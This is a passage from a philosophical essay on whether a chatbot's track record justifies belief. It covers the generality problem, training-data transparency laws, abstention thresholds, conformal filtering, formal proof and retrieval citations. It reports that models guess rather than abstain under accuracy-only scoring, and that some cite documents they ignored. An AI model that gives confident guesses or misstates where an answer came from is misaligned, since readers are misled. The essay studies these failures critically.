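Robustness analysis checks whether several different models agree on a result. Durán and Formanek describe a comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other represented populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second had 5 to 10% more of the population infected. The agreement on timing is impressive because the simulations were built so differently. Changing a few settings in one of them would have been a weaker test. Asking the same chatbot twice is more like changing the settings. Asking chatbots from different companies is better, though their overlapping training data weaken this test too.

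A chatbot's history of use by millions of people helps to justify belief in its answers only if somebody records the failures, and readers who cannot check answers don't know when they have received a false one. Providers also replace their models often, so part of the record belongs to a model that people no longer use. Durán and Formanek warn against taking a method that has worked in one field into a completely different one, which chatbot users do whenever they move from one field to another.

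A source with a good record can also make one terrible error. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's objection that a single grave error, such as identifying the wrong suspect in a crime, can be reason enough to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if its error rate has hardly changed. Durán replies that such errors arise when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. For instance, the American prescription-monitoring system NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman as a drug user because it counted her pets' medicines as hers, a possibility nobody had taken into account when assessing the system.

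He would excuse errors that are merely bad luck, and to identify them he proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same grave error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic. This test isn't well suited to chatbots, which can give a different wrong answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. A chatbot that invents a new dose for a rare medicine at each attempt could therefore appear to have been unlucky.

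Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. In simulations, experts choose the assumptions and know roughly what range of results to expect. No group of experts could do this for every subject people raise with a chatbot. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) describes how scientists use what they already know about a phenomenon to filter out a generative model's errors.

 

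*From Hallucination to Reliability* also argues that computational reliabilism is inadequate for rigorous science unless it considers where a model's errors come from, because no local defect explains a hallucination. A reader who cannot check answers has neither the scientists' knowledge of the subject nor information about where the errors come from.

A chatbot can supply one of the four sources, validation, on subjects with good answer keys, and weaker versions of the other three. That may be enough for some questions, so it is important to know which questions a given record covers.

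### The generality problem

Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of all questions correctly, 99% of those about capital cities and 40% of those about minor officials. These figures can all be true at once. If 300 in every 10,000 questions are about capitals and 200 are about minor officials, the chatbot gets 297 and 80 of these right, and it reaches 95% overall if it gets about 96% of the other 9,500 right.

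A reader asks a chatbot who was treasurer of a small town in 1987, and believes the answer. Goldman thought there was no precise threshold for justification, but suppose that a process must be right 90% of the time, and that this chatbot is right 95% of the time overall but only 40% of the time about minor officials. The reader is then justified if her process is "believing this chatbot" but not if it is "believing this chatbot about minor officials", even though both descriptions fit the same reader, chatbot and answer.

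Choosing the narrowest description doesn't help. If she asks only once, "believing this chatbot about this town's treasurer in 1987" has a single instance, so it is 100% reliable if the answer is true and 0% reliable if it is false. Every true belief would then be justified and every false one unjustified, and a lucky guess would be as justified as a true belief based on careful investigation.

Goldman recognised this problem in 1979 and tentatively suggested that the relevant processes should not be restricted to particular contents. He was worried about believing whatever the Pope asserts. If the Pope were infallible, this process would be perfectly reliable, but Goldman thought people still wouldn't regard the resulting beliefs as justified. His restriction would exclude "believing whatever this chatbot asserts" for the same reason. That would leave a process as broad as "believing what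 one reads", and the chatbot's own record would hardly matter. Computational reliabilists cannot accept this, since their theory is about the reliability of particular systems.

Another option is to keep dividing the questions until further division no longer changes the accuracy. For a language model, the findings of Smith and his coauthors suggest grouping questions largely by how much the training data contain about their subject. The treasurer would belong with other people about whom little has been written. This grouping seems sensible, but the reader may not know how much the training data contain about the subject of her question.

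Her uncertainty matters even if she knows all the accuracy figures. Let q be the probability, as far as she can tell, that her question belongs to the class that the chatbot gets right 40% of the time. Otherwise it belongs to the class with 96% accuracy. The probability that the answer is true is then

0.96(1 − q) + 0.40q = 0.96 − 0.56q

This falls below 90% once q exceeds about 11%, so she has to be almost 90% sure that she hasn't asked the wrong kind of question. Magnus's questions to ChatGPT about inductive risk and a related thesis show how hard this can be to judge.

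A reliabilist can reply that the user doesn't need to judge whether her question is well covered, because her belief is justified if it is. As with safety, this doesn't help her decide whether to believe the answer. As *From Hallucination to Reliability* points out, a process can be reliable without anyone knowing that it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes a process's global reliability, across all or many of its uses, from its local reliability, in situations closely linked to the one at hand. The chatbot's 95% measures global reliability. Under Goldman's later account of knowledge (1986), which requires both kinds, the reader probably doesn't know who the treasurer was. In this respect, the account is close to Pritchard's safety requirement.

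The problem is easier for systems with a single task. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) discuss people who make predictions with the help of AI, such as doctors classifying skin lesions. They assess reliability for a given task and a given way of using the system, but warn that good overall results can still hide failures for particular groups. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments. However well it worked in the United States, only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched the judgement of local doctors. A hospital can at least tell which country's results apply to it, whereas users of a general chatbot set a new task with each question.

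### Duede's argument about instruments

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, believes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the family of methods that includes language models. But he denies that a record of success is enough to justify this reliance, or that deep learning models inherit the kind of trust people place in scientific instruments.

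He gives two reasons not to rely on the record alone. First, developers can train many models that do equally well on the same test but behave differently in use, and they can't use the test to choose between them. Second, rare cases can be common collectively, so a test may include many of them and still miss most of the rest. Questions to chatbots are plausibly like this, since many people ask about something obscure even though very few ask about any one town's treasurer.

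Scientists can rely on more than an instrument's past record when they use it. In a Geiger counter, radiation passing through a gas in an electric field frees electrons, which free more electrons, until the charge is large enough to detect. Under the right conditions, this has to happen. A simulation works differently, but scientists know which equations it solves and when its methods of solving them apply.

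Duede argues that a deep learning model has neither advantage. No physical process directly connects the model's output to the thing it describes. Anyone with access to the parameters can write down the calculation the model performs, but nobody can say which general principles the calculation embodies or where they stop applying. A language model does have an indirect connection to events, since events lead people to write documents and the model is trained on those documents. But that connection depends on the writers, who may be mistaken or may never have written about the event.

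Duede also considers whether people could trust a model as they trust an expert. A physicist may believe a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but only because somebody has examined the proof. He argues that even if a model has reasons for its outputs, others cannot examine them. Readers can examine the evidence when the output contains it, as with a written proof, but then they are relying on the proof and not on the model's record.

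The best reliabilist reply uses Duede's own examples. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not understand how their lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone knew about pH. Duede accepts that their trust could be justified, because careful tests can establish the conditions in which a physical instrument works. A reliabilist can ask why tests were enough for Galileo's telescope but aren't enough for a language model, which also performs the same calculation every time as long as its developers don't change its parameters. *Of Opaque Oracles* uses the protein-structure program AlphaFold2 to argue that scientists can rely on an opaque system even if there is no one they trust to understand it.

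Duede answers that tests can calibrate some physical instruments but not deep learning models, because the models are mathematical functions. That difference alone doesn't explain why tests should work for instruments and not for models. A better explanation is that people can infer how an instrument will perform between the points they tested. If a mercury thermometer is accurate at 10 and 30 degrees, it will probably be accurate at 20, because mercury expands smoothly. But a chatbot that correctly names the treasurers of two towns may still get a third town's treasurer wrong.

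Reliabilists could try to find a similar regularity in language models. The formula that Smith and his coauthors fitted to the quality of references is a rough start. Duede would probably welcome the attempt, since he expects the justification for relying on these models to come from experiments on them. But a reader can use such a formula only if she knows how well the training data cover her question. A thermometer's scale shows the range of temperatures it can measure, but the reader has no similar guide for her question about the treasurer.

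## The view that sound training data make a sound source

A reader who can't tell whether a model's record covers her question might look instead at what the model learned from. If it learned chemistry from good textbooks, perhaps she can trust it on chemistry about as much as she trusts them. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Angjelin Hila claims more generally that a language model is as good a source as the texts it learned from, and that if those texts are inaccurate or badly reasoned, it will reproduce their errors.

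Hila reasons that a model cannot test what it has learned against the world or examine the grounds for it, so it can only pass on what people have already established. People often do the same. Students get most of their abstract knowledge from textbooks and classrooms, and engineers rely on equations that others proved.

The best case for this inheritance claim is probably a comparison with an encyclopedia. Few readers know who wrote an entry, and fewer could test it. Readers trust it because the writers drew on published work and the editors had rules about what could go in. A defender of the claim can say that a model's indifference to truth doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter in the machine that prints Pritchard's newspaper. Good sources also have an advantage over a record of correct answers, because testers can only score the questions they ask, whereas editing rules apply to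 every entry, including untested ones.

However, a language model produces new sentences, while an encyclopedia contains only those its editors approved. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, it was probably not copying them from three inaccurate documents. Hila accepts that hallucinations may limit how reliably models pass on their data. Some errors would remain even if every training document were true, as a later section explains.

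A model can also be more accurate than the average document it was trained on. Suppose that 11 documents each give a date for a battle, that each has a 70% chance of being right, and that their mistakes are independent. A model that answers with the majority's date will be right about 92% of the time. But web pages often copy one another, and 11 copies of one page are no more reliable than the original.

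### Whether corrections survive training

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, qualifies the inheritance claim by noting that texts are usually sound because people found and corrected earlier mistakes. He gives the example of fever, which people have judged by touch, thermometer readings and agreed thresholds. Each exposed errors in the others, and doctors revised their estimate of normal body temperature.

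A model trained on medical texts can inherit the results of this work, but Reynolds argues that this happens only if the corrections survive both the selection of texts and the training. Once training ends, a new discovery cannot change what the model has stored, though the discovery may still affect the model's answers through retrieval or another live check.

He illustrates the difference with the statement that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. If a laboratory measured this with a calibrated instrument, the laboratory's logs and later checks can expose a mistake. A model without tools might write the same sentence because such figures are common in that kind of text, in which case nothing connects the figure to the sample.

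A correction could get lost in the training data. Suppose a newspaper prints a wrong casualty figure and forty websites copy the story. The newspaper then publishes a short correction, which two websites repeat. Someone who looks up the story on the newspaper's own site will probably see the correction, but the training data may contain 41 texts with the wrong figure and three with the right one. Pretraining will then tend to make the wrong figure more probable. Wikipedia and textbooks replace their mistakes in later versions, so their corrections should survive better if developers collect those versions.

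Training can also separate a claim from the person who made it and the grounds they gave. A statement that a drug is safe deserves more weight on a regulator's website than in the manufacturer's advertising, and Goldman's novice could use the source to judge the statement. A model doesn't store its training text as separate documents, so it may repeat the statement without indicating where it came from.

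### What developers can do, and what it costs

Most developers filter their data. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how they filtered the data for TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. They removed documents with fewer than 50 words or with unusual amounts of punctuation, capital letters or digits. For most languages, they also removed documents in which more than half of the paragraphs largely repeated text from elsewhere in the data.

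These rules don't test whether a document is true, so they keep a falsehood in tidy prose and discard a one-sentence correction on a page of its own. Removing duplicates stops a copied error from counting many times, but it also removes some of the repetition that helps a model learn facts.

Filtering for quality may not remove a political slant either. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data behind Olmo 3 and used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They found 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the main pretraining text, and 1.66 in the smaller, more heavily filtered text used in the next stage of training. The classifier makes many mistakes, so these ratios are rough, but the filtering doesn't seem to have changed the slant much.

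Tilde's developers also tried to remove Russian state propaganda. They started with blacklists of websites that bodies such as Latvia's National Electronic Mass Media Council had banned. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they used a statistical method to sort that text into 200 clusters of documents with similar vocabulary. They dropped the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

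The blacklists target particular publishers, but the clusters group text only by topic. A careful Russian history of the siege of Leningrad shares many words with propaganda about the war in Ukraine, so the filter could easily have removed both. It also did not target falsehoods on other subjects, and the developers applied it only to Russian.

The 5% loss is concentrated in a few topics. If the formula that Smith and his coauthors fitted to scholarly references holds for facts in general, it gives a rough idea of the effect. A topic that loses 5% of its texts hardly moves along the formula's curve, but one that loses 90% moves as far as if its literature had shrunk from 1,000 works to 100. Texts in other languages will make up for some of this, though probably not for events covered mainly in Russian.

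Bergmanis and colleagues compared Tilde's base model with others on five benchmarks covering grammar, reading comprehension and exam-style knowledge. The scores can't show whether the filter made the model less likely to repeat propaganda, so it is hard to say what Tilde gained from the filter.

Somebody also has to decide which texts are sound. For TildeOpen, public regulators chose some of the banned websites and a company's engineers chose the topics. Many people in Latvia would probably accept both decisions. But a government that wanted to hide its crimes could have its regulator ban the websites that report them, and a developer who followed that list could also describe the data as carefully filtered. A reader therefore needs a reason to trust whoever filtered the data.

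Developers can label documents instead of removing them, for example by putting each document's web address in front of its text during training. The model could then learn that text from a medical reference work differs from text from a forum, and developers could steer its answers towards the medical kind. Labelling loses no coverage and might preserve some information about who said what. But labels don't make the documents true, and a model that can invent a reference can presumably also attach a respected label to a false statement.

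Developers can also pay to license reference works, which can improve coverage of specialised subjects such as drug interactions, where a free web page may be out of date. But reference works alone could not supply the ten trillion tokens used to train a model like GPT-6 Astra. A developer who used nothing else would have to build a much smaller model or train it on the same books many times.

Licensing can also make the data harder to inspect. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, note that the image generator Bria 3.2 was trained only on licensed data, and that the European Union's disclosure form requires relatively little detail about such data, so outsiders may know least about the best texts.

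### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can examine training data directly only if the developers publish them, as the developers of Olmo, nanochat and Switzerland's Apertus have done. But the developers of many models that people call open release only the parameters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

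When the training text is public, software can search it for the origins of an answer. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops Olmo, has a tool called OLMoTrace that finds long passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in its training data, and shows the user the documents. A match proves that the words were in the data, but not that the document caused the answer or that the answer is true. The words "was born on 3 July" would match many documents about other people, and a correct answer in new wording might have no match.

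Tracing can still reveal much about why a model makes a statement. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, studied small Pythia and OLMo 2 models to find out where chatbots learn to say that they are not conscious. She searched four bodies of training text and followed the models through 66 saved stages of pretraining and, for OLMo 2, three stages of post-training. The standard denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues developers had chosen for fine-tuning. She concludes that neither these denials nor claims to be conscious are evidence about what goes on inside the models. A similar search could also show that a factual claim came from a handful of documents chosen by a developer. She points out that outsiders cannot do this for the leading commercial models, because their training stages and data are not public.

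For those models, the public has to rely on what the law makes companies disclose. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum it must include. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, such as copyright and data protection. Providers must therefore state where the data came from, how they respected limits on text mining and how they removed illegal content, but not how accurate the data are.

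Blankvoort and colleagues drew up 242 questions for judging these summaries. When they searched in January 2026, they found only five documents to score, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI has since published its summary for GPT-6 Astra. The summary for Apertus scored 93% for transparency. A Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model, which may not have been meant as an official summary, scored 33%. In answer to the question of whether the developers used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the law on personal information. Even a model trained on astrology columns could get a perfect score, because the score measures only how clearly a company has described its data.

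Companies now have more reason to comply. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It first used these powers that month to ask leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

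California's Training Data Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says it requires developers to post a high-level summary of the training data, covering 12 categories of information, for any generative AI system released since January 2022. Elon Musk's xAI sued to overturn the law. Swift (2026) reports in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* that the company compares its data to the secret formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters say it requires only an "ingredient label". In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that an appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November. Even if the law survives, it doesn't expressly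 require a searchable list of individual works, so a reader couldn't use the summaries to look up the documents behind an answer.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) criticises the disclosures under both laws as vague. OpenAI's Californian summary, for instance, lists much the same broad kinds of source as its summary for GPT-6 Astra. Orr doubts that longer lists would be enough, because they would not explain why developers chose some data over others. Companies don't reveal how their web crawlers decide which pages to collect. Research suggests that crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions, which would matter to a reader asking about a small town in Latvia.

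Training data is among the subjects on which AI companies are most opaque, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025). Developers' average score on the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new criteria and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while the lowest group averaged about 15.

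### Would full disclosure tell a reader what to believe?

Magnus objects that even if a company disclosed all its training data, readers wouldn't know how likely a particular answer is to be true. He is clearly right about summaries of training data as general as the one for GPT-6 Astra.

The objection is weaker for models whose training text is public. In experiments by Gu and his coauthors, nanochat almost never answered correctly when its training data contained no document with the answer. A user who knew that her question was one of these would know not to believe nanochat's answer. Like the thermometer's scale, the training text can help show where the model stops working.

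But Gu and his coauthors already knew the correct answers and searched for those. A reader who doesn't know the correct answer can search only for the one the chatbot gave her. If she finds no document that supports it, she has a reason to doubt it. If she finds one, she has to decide whether to believe the document. The document is then her source, and the model has only helped her find it.

Finding that the data cover a question is also much less informative than finding that they don't. Even when the answer was in the training text, nanochat usually failed to give it from memory. Larger models do better, but nobody can work out how much better by reading their training data. That requires asking the models questions with known answers and measuring how accuracy changes with the number of supporting documents. Smith and his coauthors did something like this for references without seeing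 the companies' data.

Training data are therefore more useful for interpreting a model's record than for replacing it. A provider has the full text, so before showing an answer, it could count the documents that support the answer, check how often answers with that much support had turned out to be true, and either give the reader that rate or withhold the answer. It could do this without publishing its data, but the reader would have to trust the provider's figures.

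## The view that each answer should carry its own guarantee

A provider that withholds poorly supported answers is vouching for individual answers rather than for the model as a whole. Some researchers think individual answers are what should be guaranteed. A reader who asks who was treasurer of a small town in 1987 gains little from knowing that a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and she can't tell how well its training data cover the town. If the answer came with its own guarantee, she wouldn't need to know the chatbot's overall accuracy or how well its training data cover the town.

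A guarantee for each answer could take several forms. The system might answer only when it is confident enough, or software might delete claims that fall below a chosen standard. A program might check a proof of the answer, or the system might show the documents behind the answer. Only a proof guarantees a particular statement, and few of the questions people ask have answers that can be proved.

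### Abstaining below a stated confidence

A test that marks answers only right or wrong gives a model no incentive to say "I don't know." Guessing an unknown birthday from 365 dates earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on such a test, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

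*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their work published in *Nature* in 2026, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave wrong answers far more often.

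Kalai and his coauthors propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold, t, and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

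With t = 0.75, an error loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2.) A model that is 90% sure gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 points. At exactly 75%, it makes no difference whether the model answers. The random guess at a birthday now loses almost three points on average. If SimpleQA had deducted three points per error, GPT-5 mini would have scored about −46 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −210, which reverses their ranking.

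Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams use them, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and his coauthors add that mainstream benchmarks, not just special tests for hallucination, should use such penalties and state the threshold to the model. If the threshold is unstated, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another. A single model can in principle do best at every threshold if it is told which one applies.

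### Who scores this way

Anthropic's net score subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones. This amounts to a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though its accuracy was higher.

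*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions that penalises wrong guesses. The testing company Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026 and reports a hallucination rate alongside accuracy and the net score. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. The benchmark also counts towards the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy makes up 10% of version 5.0 of the index and avoiding hallucinations 5%, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning.

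Those weights discourage wild guessing even though accuracy counts for twice as much. A model might get half the questions right and a quarter wrong, and abstain on the rest. Replacing one abstention with a guess would then raise its combined score on average only if the guess had about a two-in-three chance of being right.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial products that answer from retrieved documents and deducted four points per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. It did not tell them about the penalty, because it aimed to measure how readily the products, as sold, decline to answer. This departs from the proposal to state the threshold, but it is closer to what a reader experiences because, as the *Nature* paper concedes, users rarely state how confident they want an answer to be.

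### Whether models follow the rule

The *Nature* paper tested stated thresholds on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of three and nine points, each scored below zero and would have done better to abstain on every question.

The same experiment showed how accuracy scores discourage a simple remedy. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged that its answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the question stated a penalty of one point, the remedy raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

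Smaller models do much worse at following a threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed the abstention rate with that line and slightly lowered it without the line, so the models were responding to the wording of the instruction rather than the threshold.

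Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare that figure with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Training did not reliably solve the problem. A version of OLMo 3 trained to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5, but only 17% at the more permissive threshold of 0.3, which was not used in training. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but asking for a short reply still made it abstain much less.

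These models are far weaker than the leading ones, which did respond to thresholds. Still, the results are a reason not to treat frequent abstention as a sign that a model can identify the questions it would get wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule of this kind gives a model an incentive to abstain at the right times but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right.

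Software outside the model can also apply the threshold. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability, and had software withhold any answer whose probability was below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the software let through answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those were right. At 0.75 it let through 17%, of which 82% were right, and at 0.9 only 4%, of which 89% were right. When the models had to answer every question, they got between 35% and 61% right, so the stricter thresholds withheld many correct answers.

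An answer that passes such a threshold comes with a guarantee that the system was at least, say, 75% confident in it. This helps the reader only if answers with that much confidence are right at least 75% of the time on questions like hers.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A long answer usually contains many claims, and withholding the whole answer because one claim is doubtful would waste the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed deleting only the doubtful claims. Their software splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those that score below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, they adapted conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to choose a cut-off with a known error rate. Those errors come from a set of calibration prompts whose answers people have checked claim by claim.

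Suppose the provider has 99 calibration prompts and wants at most 10% of filtered answers to contain a false claim. For each prompt, it records the highest score given to a false claim, or zero if every claim was true. Deleting all claims with that score or less would have left only true ones. The provider then sorts the 99 recorded scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If that score is 0.82, the software will delete every claim that scores 0.82 or less from each new answer.

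This works because a new prompt that comes from the same source as the other 99 has no reason to rank higher or lower than they do. If someone checked its answer and recorded the highest score of a false claim, that score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the cut-off removes every false claim. With n calibration prompts and a target error rate α, the provider takes the score in position

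(n + 1)(1 − α)

rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The reasoning assumes nothing about how the model works or how good the confidence scores are. If the scores were random, the guarantee would still hold, but the cut-off would be so high that the software would delete nearly everything. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claim, so how much of the answer survives also matters. Mohri and Hashimoto reported guaranteeing correctness rates of 80–90% on factual questions and mathematics problems while keeping most of the original output.

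An answer can mislead even when every claim the software keeps is true. If an answer says that a medicine is safe for most adults but dangerous in pregnancy, and the warning gets a low score, the software will delete it and keep the reassurance.

### An average over prompts

The 90% is an average over prompts like those in the calibration set, not a probability for the reader's question. Suppose 80% of prompts are about famous people and 20% are about obscure people. Filtered answers contain no false claims 97% of the time for famous people, but only 62% of the time for obscure people. The average is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%, so the provider has met its guarantee. But a reader who asks about an obscure person has a 38% chance of getting an answer with a false claim.

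The average changes with the mix of prompts. If half the prompts were about obscure people, only 79.5% of the filtered answers would be free of errors, even with the same model, software and cut-off. A provider that calibrates on last year's questions, or on questions its own staff wrote, has no guarantee about its answers to the questions people ask today.

The true rate for a particular cut-off also depends on which calibration prompts happen to be chosen. It typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points in either direction with 99 prompts, and by about one point with 999.

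Moon's experiments illustrate how much a change of questions can matter. The method set its cut-off from checked examples, as conformal methods do, though it was not conformal and carried no formal guarantee. Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and then applied it to PopQA, with equal numbers of questions from each level of popularity. At a threshold of 0.75, the software let through answers to 29% of the PopQA questions, and fewer than 75% of those answers were right. The models would have scored better by abstaining on everything. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the threshold to TriviaQA made the software too cautious instead. Readers would much prefer too much caution, but the provider can't tell which mistake it is making without checking answers to the new questions.

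A provider could calibrate separately for medicines, local government or obscure people. This would make the guarantee more relevant, but each group would need its own checked examples. When Moon calibrated one model's threshold on 100 questions, the model did worse than if it had always abstained, and it took 200 questions to do better. Nobody could collect 200 checked questions about the treasurers of one small town. This is the generality problem again. The method attaches a number to each answer, but that number describes a group of questions that somebody had to choose.

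### Machine-checked proof

A proof doesn't depend on which other questions people ask. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or language models write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small core program checks each step against fixed rules of logic. If every step passes, the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions, unless the checker is faulty.

It makes no difference who wrote the proof or why. A language model may try thousands of faulty proofs before one passes, and that proof is as good as one from a careful mathematician. Pritchard's complaint that models are indifferent to truth does not matter here, because the checker catches every invalid step.

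However, the checker certifies only that a conclusion follows from a formal statement of the problem. Suppose a chatbot says that a child who weighs 20 kg should receive 300 mg of a medicine, because the dose is 15 mg per kilogram. A proof can show that 20 × 15 = 300, but not that the child weighs 20 kg or that 15 mg per kilogram is a safe dose. Someone could enter both as assumptions, but the proof would be just as valid if they were false. Similarly, a proof that a program meets its written specification doesn't show that the specification describes what users need.

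The formal statement may also mean something different from what the reader thinks. Every division in Lean has to produce some value, so by convention dividing by zero gives zero, and Lean will accept a proof that 1/0 = 0. Subtracting 3 from 2 also gives zero in the natural numbers, which can't be negative. Anyone who doesn't know these conventions could read a correct theorem as a false claim about ordinary arithmetic. Someone who can read the formal language therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original question. This is easier than checking the proof by hand, because the statement is usually much shorter.

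Proof is therefore an excellent guarantee for mathematics and for some claims about software, but it is almost no help in checking someone's birthday, because a birthday doesn't follow from axioms.

### Retrieval with citations

For questions about the world, systems usually cite a document in place of a proof. A system with retrieval typically turns the question into one or more search queries and looks for matching passages on the web or in a private collection. It may match words or compare lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. The software ranks the results, labels the best passages, and puts them into the model's prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model includes the labels in its answer, and the software turns them into links. Some systems instead write the answer first and then search for passages that support it.

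A citation gives the reader a document to consult. It restores information about who made a claim and on what grounds, which pretraining tends to lose. But a citation alone doesn't guarantee that the document is accurate, that it supports the sentence next to the link, or that the model used it. A later section examines how often citations support the claims attached to them and whether readers open them.

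Retrieval also does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and his coauthors point out that when a search finds nothing useful, grading answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing over abstaining. A system that has learned to guess from memory may therefore also guess when its search fails.

### When memory and document disagree

If a model ignores a document it was given but cites it anyway, the citation misstates where the answer came from. *Memory vs. Context?*, the September 2026 study of 31 models, tested whether models ignore the text they are given, using prompts such as a statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about what Poland's capital is. It used 47,299 of these prompts about 218 countries, and smaller sets about athletes, books, companies and official languages.

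On average, the models gave the memorised answer 58% of the time for official languages, 30% for capitals and 7% for company headquarters. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, partly because they had memorised more. Some of the small models had memorised none of the book authors, so they had no memorised answer to give instead of the false statement. How often a country appears in text had a clear effect in only about half of the models, and the effect disappeared in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

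Small changes to the prompt could matter more than any of this. Rewording the question shifted Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by as much as 95 percentage points. One version of Pythia, an older family of open models, followed a false statement in the prompt in 29% of its answers, but in 93% when an irrelevant passage about plant cells separated the statement from the question. The same passage had the opposite effect on several newer models. Post-training made Qwen3 models rely less on memory and one type of Ministral model rely more on it.

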